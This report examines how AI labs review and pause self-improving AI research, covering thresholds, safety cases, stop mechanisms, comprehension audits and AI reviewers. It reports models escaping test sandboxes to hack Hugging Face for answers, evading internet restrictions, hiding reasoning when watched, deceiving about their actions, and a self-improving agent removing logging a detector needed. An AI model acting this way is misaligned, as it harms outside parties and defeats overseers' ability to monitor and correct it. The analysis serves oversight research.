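Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. They have no vote on whether to train or release a model, but they could in principle replace directors who let a dangerous project go ahead.

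That power has looked weaker since Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's securities filing that the founders would largely run the company through a special share. Together with the employees, they could overrule the trust. The trust would take over once enough founders had left, but Mowshowitz thinks it is meant more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

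Reviewers on a company's own staff see the most of its work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, assigns review to a Safety Advisory Group drawn from leaders across the company. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The group's members can learn about a problem the day it arises, but they work for the leaders who can overrule them.

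The timing of the review also matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models that the company has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. A model can help build its successor as soon as staff start using it, which may be months before release. A committee that can veto only the release could not stop that work.

### Thresholds that trigger a review

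Each new model may be only slightly better than the last, so a company could make large advances without reaching an obvious point to pause and reflect. A threshold sets that point in advance by requiring the company to review a model or add safeguards when the model shows a certain capability.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of model capability. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must also be in place during development. The levels apply to AI self-improvement, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical capabilities.

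OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model is Critical if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

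On paper this is a real power to stop research, but the speed test would come late. No one could confirm that the model had crossed the threshold until after three months at five times the 2024 pace, equal to 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The research-scientist test could give earlier warning if people agreed on what counted as superhuman.

#### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, used to have a simple trigger. If a model reached a threshold, the company would stop training unless it could be certain that the model would be safe, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it. The version of March 2025 had two thresholds for AI research:

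- A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who worked remotely. The company then had to strengthen its protection against theft and make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.
- A model reached the higher one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", a measure that combines growth in computing power with better ways of using it. This called for security that could keep even a hostile state from stealing the model.

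Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the revised policy, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of its planned safeguards and submit its risk reports to outside reviewers without major conflicts of interest.

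The threshold at issue in November 2026 concerns progress that AI has sharply accelerated, whether the company observes that acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the filing, instead reports that Anthropic might soon reach the threshold and had not found that any current model exceeded it. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if a company can meet the threshold through its forecast while none of its existing models has crossed it.

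Counting expected progress is sensible, because a company that waited for clear proof might develop several more models before it had any. But the company makes the forecast itself, and Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had not always noticed past accelerations promptly and might miss future ones.

The consequences of meeting the threshold are less impressive. The old policy would have stopped training, while the 2026 policy calls for flexible responses. Anthropic said it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build frontier models with full autonomy and no meaningful human oversight or understanding. It was considering a policy change to preserve human control. The announcement gave investors and the public a useful warning, but the rule that would limit the research was still under discussion.

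### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an OpenAI experiment harmed a company that had no part in it. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. The models cheated by escaping from the isolated test environment and breaking into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21.

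This was at least partly safety research, since developers run such tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, and it happened before any decision about release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who compares the case to a new aircraft falling on people during a test flight. Hugging Face's staff had not volunteered for the experiment, and a research ethics committee would probably not have counted them as participants. A review limited to the model's eventual users would also have left them out.

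Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic then searched 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta and Google disclosed incidents of their own in August and September. Searching old logs is evidently a productive form of review, but these companies could have discovered the incidents earlier if somebody had been watching the runs.

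The day before it described the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn another internal model, which had posted its test results on the public internet despite an instruction to keep them private. Researchers improved the safeguards before staff could use the model again. One employee saw the withdrawal as a good sign because OpenAI had given up a popular system even though this slowed its own research somewhat. No law required the withdrawal, and nobody outside the company could have forced it.

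### OpenAI's August pause

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model tries things and receives rewards for the results the developer wants. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller ones to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

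OpenAI's handling of Astra is one of the clearest cases of a threshold affecting research as well as release. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical capabilities and extended its monitoring to every use of the model that involved tools. It also applied its strictest security controls to Astra, and many training and testing jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to safer systems. The monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

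The company also required its monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they had to pause the run (Forlini, 2026). This burden of proof is sensible because staff must pause when they are uncertain, without first having to prove that the model is dangerous.

The pause did not settle whether Astra was safe. Outside testers found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI had used some of the pause well, but it had not promised to delay the release until it got a particular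 answer.

### The September pause and the new safety cases

On September 20, soon after the new arrangements began, a research model in training got around the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had prepared a safety case for the run, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run was acceptably safe. The argument depended on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded.

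The first assumption was false. The monitoring did produce an alert, which a human reviewer acknowledged, but the run did not stop automatically as intended. Staff were confused about whether they should have stopped it, and they did so by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The people watching had the information and the authority to act, but they acted far more slowly than the August rule seems to have called for.

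OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system again. It abandoned further training of the model involved and resumed work on the other models on October 1, without live internet access.

On September 28, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published guidelines for reviewing frontier reinforcement learning runs in advance. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any such run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities can appear unexpectedly as models improve.

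According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the guidelines would let a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each veto a training run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. These vetoes are a stronger check than a single adviser whom everyone can ignore, although each person with a veto still works for the company and presumably wants the model to succeed.

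One recommendation especially relevant to self-developing AI is that staff should be able to trace everywhere a misaligned model's output has gone, including any training data it produced and any grades it gave another model's answers. Without this record, a team might delete the faulty model but leave its mistakes in the successor.

A safety case for an agent that rewrites its own software may depend on the agent having no network access and no way to edit its tests. Both could be true when the managers sign, but a rewrite accepted that night could make either one false. The managers would therefore also have to list the assumptions their approval depends on and have an independent program check them before every rewrite takes effect. The September run is a warning because the assumption that failed was about the environment, and the people who wrote the case had believed it.

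#### Gates before internal use

By November OpenAI had organised its reviews around three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test a model in closed environments. In the second, employees use it for practical work, and in the third, it goes to outside users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may take part in these decisions, and the directors' committee may oversee them.

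The review before internal use matters most for self-developing AI because it comes before employees use the model on the company's own code. It doesn't cover everything, since models already do some research inside the closed environments before this review, and a company can build a successor with an older model that passed its review long ago.

OpenAI also built a central system, Control Room, that can stop a research job without relying on the job's own software. The program running the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces output. If staff or an automated monitor has halted the job, the request fails. The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* also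 reports that any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.

In September, stopping a run took two and a half hours, and most of that time went on deciding whether to stop it. The system can stop a run in 35 seconds, but it speeds up the decision only when the monitor has permission to stop the run itself or when staff follow a rule that leaves little to argue about.

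Internal review has stopped at least one release. In late September, OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the company planned to continue training from the same base model. Altman described the cancellation as a normal business decision, since users would not have liked the model. This makes it weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears, because it would be harder to stop a model that customers wanted but reviewers did not trust.

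### When a rival may not stop

Safety reviewers at a company will eventually hear the objection that stopping a project is pointless if someone else carries on. This argument has already shaped companies' rules. Anthropic cited competitors when it dropped its pledge, and OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

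Conitzer examines the objection with a simple game. Two companies each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the company that does it, but it also causes expected damage, *r*, which both companies suffer equally. If both start, their risks may add up, or they may share a single risk that is no greater than if only one had started. The table gives the payoff to one company, labelled "you".

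| Assumption | Both start | Only you start | Only your rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, *r* = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Risks add up, *r* = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| Risks add up, *r* = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| One shared risk, *r* = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the two projects' risks add together, starting changes your payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever your rival does. At *r* = 1/4 you do better by starting, and both companies gain if both start. At *r* = 3/4 each company still does better by starting, but both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which people often have in mind when they talk about an AI race, and it arises when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. At *r* = 3/2 your own project would hurt you more than it helped, so you do better by holding back even if your rival goes ahead.

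The objection is strongest when the risk is shared. Conitzer imagines two tenants who like candles and live in a house that may be so flammable that a single candle would burn it down. A tenant living there alone would never light one. But if the neighbour is going to light candles anyway, holding back won't save the house, so the tenant might as well enjoy some too. Both tenants holding back is a stable outcome, and so is both lighting candles.

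Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up burning the huge candles, and suggests habit as an explanation. The tenants used to burn tiny, harmless candles, and they carried on when the shops had only huge ones. AI companies may likewise expect each other to push ahead because they did so when their systems were weaker.

The same payoffs determine how much a company must trust its rival before holding back makes sense. Suppose the risk is shared and the rival will start with probability *p*. Holding back gives the company −*pr* on average, and starting gives it 1 − *r* whatever the rival does. Holding back is the better choice if *p* is less than 1 − 1/*r*. At *r* = 3/2, the chance that the rival starts must be below one in three. At *r* = 10, it need only be below nine in ten. The more executives think the danger exceeds the benefit, the less assurance they need about their rivals. Some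 apparent disputes about a competitor's good faith may therefore be disputes about *r*, which Conitzer thinks nobody understands yet.

Better information about rivals would help in the middle of this range. Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just occasional decisions to slow down. Unlike an unannounced pause, one that a competitor can check lowers *p*.

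The game also leaves out how much rivals learn from each other. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They learn from American models and published ideas, among other things, so they lose some of this help if American developers slow down. The article concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back is therefore less of a disadvantage than the usual objection assumes, at least for a company in front. This is less reassuring for a company whose nearest rival is nearby and almost as advanced.

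### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, would start in January instead of November, or later if security and alignment had not improved enough. No incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

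The company thus held back without a promise from its rivals, although thezvi had concluded from the company's securities filing that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Investors did not seem to mind, and the shares rose by almost 16% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence of how much the company will lose from the delay if a competitor releases a better model in February.

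Pausing one training run also differs from deciding not to start recursive self-improvement. Smaller-scale research and the use of existing models continued during the pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, about 5% to 7% of the announced six weeks. This estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but even a delay several times longer would be small. If delay is the only purpose, the pause achieved very little compared with what Anthropic gave up.

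Amodei's case rests partly on how Anthropic uses the time. Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety, security, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were also moving. Anthropic fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved sensitive training to isolated computers, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Better security is useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule, partly because a thief who copied the model would gain the benefits of the race without having taken any of the precautions. According to Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This restriction is modest, but it applies at the point where a model starts to help develop its successors.

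In Conitzer's game, such work lowers *r* for the company's own project. If the risks of different projects add up, the company benefits even when nobody follows its example. Giving up a tenth of the project's benefit is worthwhile if this reduces the expected damage by more than a tenth. If the risk is shared, a careless rival can still cause the disaster, so the precautions help much less unless the rival adopts them too.

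Precedent therefore matters a great deal to Amodei's argument. He says he has told new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and claims that those companies then became more interested in the same practices. The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy is better evidence. After Anthropic published it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed their own frameworks, and California and New York later wrote the idea into law, as thezvi acknowledges in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an otherwise critical account.

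In the same account, thezvi argues that Anthropic made later cooperation harder, both between companies and with governments, by abandoning earlier commitments that others had relied on. A rival deciding whether to match a six-week delay may well remember that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also objects that Anthropic, by staying near the front of a race to spread good practices, encourages others to race as well. If its standards are too low, competitors may copy those standards as well as its speed.

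OpenAI's leaders published a proposal within hours of Amodei's essay, suggesting flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities. They may have been responding to the delay or may have had the statement ready, but they did not announce a matching pause in training. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments before new training and before internal use, and to let regulators block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a narrower response. If automated research passes a dangerous threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into work that makes further automation safer. Anthropic's transfer of engineers is a voluntary version of this, which the company can reverse at any time.

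## Human review of research done largely by machines

Vetoes, pauses and safety cases all need someone who understands the research well enough to judge it. Ethics review assumes that a researcher with this understanding writes a proposal, answers the committee's questions and then does roughly what the proposal described. If an AI system chooses the experiments and runs most of them, the proposal can't list them, and the person who signed it may learn about them later from a summary the system wrote.

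Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is their term for the difference between the oversight a project needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, because agents leave much fuller records than people do and could free researchers to spend more time checking. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work to check, and researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to find mistakes.

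### When a project should go back to its reviewers

Suppose that an ethics committee approves a university team's coding agent, which rewrites itself, on three conditions: the agent has no network access, it cannot edit its tests, and a doctoral student reads every rewrite it keeps. A week later, the team has met all three conditions, but the version the committee assessed no longer exists, and the student has read the fourth rewrite and cannot say why the agent made it. A more detailed proposal would not have helped, because nobody knew how the agent would change when the team applied.

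One-off approval can still work if the committee approves limits that software can enforce, rather than a plan, and the approval remains valid only while those limits are in place.

Scheduled re-review is harder to avoid because it happens whether or not anyone reports a problem. It is also good at catching drift, in which many changes, each too small to report, add up to a system nobody would have approved. But a fixed schedule does not adjust to the pace of the research.

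The third option is to name certain changes in advance and suspend the approval when one of them occurs. This follows the research most closely, but it relies on someone noticing the change and admitting that it counts. Critics saw that reliance as the weak point of the American review of dangerous virus research. Wherever possible, the triggers should therefore be events that software can detect.

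Existing proposals already include most of the triggers for human review listed below. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, want auditors to follow large training runs, internal use, release and the response to incidents. They also want a team to re-establish its understanding of a system after an expert leaves, within about two months if the system is important. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking AI systems' permissions, the high-stakes decisions they influence and their attempts to subvert the research. The following triggers combine these proposals with the distinction between changing an agent's behaviour and changing how it improves.

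| Change that sends the project back | Why the earlier approval no longer holds |
|---|---|
| The system may edit something new, such as its tests, its monitor or its procedure for writing changes | Reviewers relied on checks that it can now alter |
| It gains network access, new tools or much more computing power | Reviewers assumed that it could do less damage |
| AI takes over a decision that a person used to make, such as which results to accept | The person named in the proposal no longer controls that step |
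| Its output will enter a large training run, internal use or a public release | Mistakes can now reach successors or users |
| It evades a restriction, or an assumption in the safety case proves false | Part of the evidence for safety was wrong |
| The last person who understood an important part leaves | Nobody can answer for that part |
| A different model takes over monitoring or review | Reviewers tested the old one |

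Ordinary rewrites within the limits would not require new approval. By this list, one approval would probably have covered all 99 proposals in the main AIDE² experiment. Letting one of the discovered agents write the proposals would have required another approval first, because it changed how later versions were produced. A scheduled review would still be a useful backstop, especially if the reviewers compared the current system with the one they last approved.

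### Evidence that people are checking less

All these reviews assume that people still read the work they are reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues looked for evidence of this in open-source software, where a programmer proposes a change as a "pull request" and somebody else usually reads it before it is added to the shared code. They studied 2,135 AI-related collections of code belonging to 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026, counting between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter.

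Among regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted in a quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. The share of changes that another person formally reviewed stayed near 80% where there was no sign of AI use, but reviewers commented less. In early 2024 they left almost four comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026 they left 1.8 on changes with no sign of AI use and 1.4 on changes with it.

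Part of this fall comes from the changes getting longer, but reviewers also wrote fewer comments on each one. Going by the monthly figures, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. Changes with detected AI use were longer still and also received about 1.1 comments each.

The least-reviewed work came from 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in one quarter. Their share of all accepted changes rose from about 5% to 15%. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but a fifth in June 2026. The decline was much smaller in projects that were active throughout.

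Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a careful reader may find nothing wrong or an AI tool may have already removed the obvious mistakes. The line counts also include files that no one would normally read, such as code generated by other software. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only when it left a trace, as it had in 17% of pull requests by the end. The group with "no sign of AI" must therefore include a good deal of AI-written code. Private code at the leading companies may follow a different pattern.

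Evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic also suggests that people are checking less of the machines' work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic found that its staff intervened 3.3 times per session with its coding agent in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so some of the extra trust was probably deserved. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so people there still do it, but a company in a hurry has a reason to stop.

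#### Learning less with an assistant

People may also be getting worse at reviewing this research. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. More than half had at least seven years' experience. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

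The group with the assistant averaged about four points fewer out of 27, a difference Shen and Tamkin put at 17%, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is much of the work of reviewing AI-written code. It was probably widest there because participants without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others who also had it write the code, but then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the two may have been keener to learn.

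The experiment covered one library in a session of about an hour and used an assistant based on GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current agents. It measured learning and did not test whether anyone would approve a dangerous change. Still, Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because people can delegate to them without working out what to ask.

### How little reaches a person at Anthropic

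Machines now do most of the checking too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, an automated monitor screened every action before the agent could carry it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000.

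A second system examines transcripts, the records of what agents have done. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the system flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most urgent cases go to people. If each case is one transcript, people see one in 2,000 of those flagged. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two per 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People would then see between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts this way.

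Dividing the 50 weekly cases by a billion monthly decisions would give a meaningless figure, because actions and transcripts are different units and one transcript can contain many actions. The published figures also do not include how many blocked actions a person looks at. The totals would allow only two to five decisions per transcript, so the two systems probably don't cover the same activity.

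If an average of 30,000 agents are running at any time, they work about five million hours a week, and one case reaches a person for every 100,000 hours of work. A single agent would take more than 11 years to work 100,000 hours.

This is only part of Anthropic's human oversight, since engineers also see the results of work they assign. Many of an agent's actions are also presumably routine, such as opening a file. The bigger worry is that software picks the 50 cases, so people may never see an example of any kind of misconduct it fails to detect.

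Reading transcripts at random would help, but it could still miss many problems. Suppose staff read 50 random transcripts a week for a year and found nothing wrong. They could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 870 contained a problem they would recognise, but that still allows for more than 50,000 bad transcripts every week. Sending people far more cases risks overloading them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% report burnout.

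### Comprehension audits

Since people can't read everything, Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the research they have approved. In a comprehension audit, independent examiners pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The proposal is new and has no track record.

1. The auditors choose a "contribution", meaning a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It could be a new training dataset or the conclusion of an experiment, and it may combine hundreds of agent runs. The auditors pick some because they are important or show warning signs, and others at random. They need continuing access to the company's systems to do this, so the audits would suit embedded auditors.
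2. They study the code, results and records of decisions without telling the team. They may use AI to find their way around, but must understand the work well enough to question people about it.
3. The team gets short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Its members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They have to show what they understood when they accepted the work, and say so if they learned something afterwards.
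4. The required depth varies. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, of how the software behaves and of the process it followed. Good familiarity is enough for the findings and the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of the trained model beyond what the field generally understands. One person need not know everything, but somebody must be able to answer on each important aspect.
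5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A single critical gap is enough to fail.
6. After a failure, the team must stop developing the contribution, and the company must hold back anything that depends on it, including systems for internal use. The restrictions stay in force during an appeal and end when the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap.
7. Repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, cost the unit its authority to release anything. The company must also withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. If failures are widespread, it has to revise its safety framework.

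Bodkin and colleagues used an AI model to draft an invented example that shows why the follow-up questions matter. In it, a team has built software that tries many training settings and automatically passes the best resulting model to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the ranking leaves out any run that stops early. When a colleague is asked to point to the code that does this, he or she finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished model could therefore have ranked first, and nobody in the room knows whether one did. The team fails, although a person had reviewed every change and all the usual indicators looked good.

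### Cost, cheating and the unexplained model

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two outside auditors about three months. The auditors would spend roughly 1,000 hours and the company's staff 150, excluding the initial training and technical access. A leading AI company could easily spare 150 hours. The estimate leaves out a larger burden, which is that staff would have to understand any work the auditors might choose to examine. Much of the speed gained from agents comes from staff not having to understand all of it. But this understanding is also the main way the audits could improve research, so a company that found them easy might not be gaining much from them.

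The small number of audits also limits what they can find. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The pilot's 22 audits would have only about a 10% chance of finding a problem that affected one contribution in 200. Random audits are therefore a good way to detect a general loss of understanding but a poor way to find a single dangerous mistake. To find one, auditors would have to rely on warning signs.

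Cheating is a serious objection, and it was common in Shen and Tamkin's early trials. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter did, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to confirm that people followed the rules. A live meeting is easier to police, and short notice makes cramming harder. Bodkin and colleagues also want to bar companies from punishing individuals for a failed audit, so that staff have less reason to bluff. Managers would still have a strong reason to coach staff, since a failure could delay a release.

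A team might also pass an audit honestly without knowing what its model will do, because a programmer can understand every line of the training code and still be unable to predict the behaviour it produces. The lowest tier of required understanding doesn't require such predictions, because every team in the industry would fail a stricter standard. The audits are partly modelled on the exams that nuclear operators take, but those exams cover machines whose principles engineers understand.

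The objection is stronger for some kinds of self-developing AI than for others. When an agent rewrites its own software, a person can read the changes, so an audit can cover most of what matters. When a model trains on data it has produced or judged, the important change is in its weights, which nobody can read in the same way. Even then, some faults begin in places people can inspect. According to Webull, a training-data bug caused Anthropic's Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours that it was only meant to learn to flag, and the company fixed the problem during training. Somebody who understood how that data entered the training could have explained the fault. Other faults will show up only in tests of the finished model, so audits do not replace those tests.

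### AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers can handle the volume. No human staff could screen a billion decisions a month before they took effect. Companies can also monitor agents constantly, which few employees would accept. Even at three in the morning, an AI reviewer could compare each of the university agent's rewrites with the ethics committee's conditions and hold any change that met a trigger until a person had looked at it. This would solve much of the timing problem, but it would add to the cost. Srikumar and Nguyen note that one set of Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations, can add more than 20% to the cost of running the model.

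Review is weaker when the reviewer and the author have a common origin. One pseudonymous OpenAI researcher wrote that staff had "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the company's Astra model produced. Two copies of a model learned from the same data, so they are likely to overlook many of the same things. If two reviewers each miss one fault in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 100. If the second overlooks 80% of the faults the first missed, both will miss eight in 100. AI judges may also favour their own output, and a model with aims of its own might deliberately let a copy's work through.

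A reviewer from another developer should share fewer of these blind spots, but probably still some, since developers train their models on much of the same public text. Companies can also test how well a reviewer performs. Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI system to sabotage the research process, for example by spoiling an experiment, to see whether the company's normal oversight catches it. The test mainly measures how well oversight catches the kinds of sabotage that the testers thought of, and the company would need to repeat it whenever it replaced the reviewer.

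Ethical judgement is harder to test in this way. A company can plant a faulty line of code and count how often the reviewer finds it, but it has no correct answer to check against when the reviewer judges whether an agent should be allowed to choose its successor's training data. Bodkin and colleagues would let AI assist human reviewers, but would require human approval until someone produces a strong safety case for doing without it. An AI reviewer could still draft questions for the ethics committee or flag projects that had crossed the committee's limits, but the committee would have to set those limits and answer for them.

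## Bias passed from one version to the next

An AI reviewer that shares the author's blind spots can miss a fault. In self-developing AI, that fault may then enter the data, instructions or tests used to produce the next version. Researchers use "bias" for several such faults, and also for something that isn't a fault.

Software that recommends fewer qualified women than men for engineering jobs has a social bias. A judge that prefers long answers to correct ones has an evaluator bias, even if it treats no group of people unfairly. Inductive bias, the *B* in Pu and colleagues' notation, is the set of preferences that lets a system learn from examples by choosing among the many rules that fit them.

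Nobody can remove inductive bias, but a particular choice within it can do harm. Suppose an agent trains only on job applications it handled quickly. If it is slow with applications in imperfect English, its successors will train on fewer of them. A rule about training examples that seems harmless then becomes a source of social bias in every later version trained under it.

### Where bias enters the improvement cycle

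Training data are the most obvious way for bias to pass from one version to the next. A model that writes practice biographies may describe nearly all nurses as women because its own training data did, and its successor then learns from those biographies. The judge that selects the examples can also add bias. If it scores one style of English slightly higher, that style will become more common in the examples it keeps, even if the model produced a balanced set.

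Memory and written instructions can carry bias without any change to the model's weights. In the Hyperagents experiment, later versions of a self-improving system inherited an instruction to skip a security check, although this fault was not a social one. Pu and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent that became more willing to take unsafe actions when it kept memories of completed tasks. Keeping memories of refusals made it safer but also led it to refuse legitimate requests. An agent that sorts job applications could similarly turn a few bad experiences into a rule about a whole group.

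Each version is selected by its benchmark results, so selection ignores anything the benchmark doesn't measure. Asking people what they prefer only partly solves this. In PRISM, a study of people's preferences among AI systems, the ranking of the models depended on who took part, what they discussed and how the researchers combined their answers. A system may also tamper with the test. In an experiment on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent, one version removed the logging that a hidden detector needed, without correcting the misbehaviour the detector was meant to catch.

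### Small losses that pass every test

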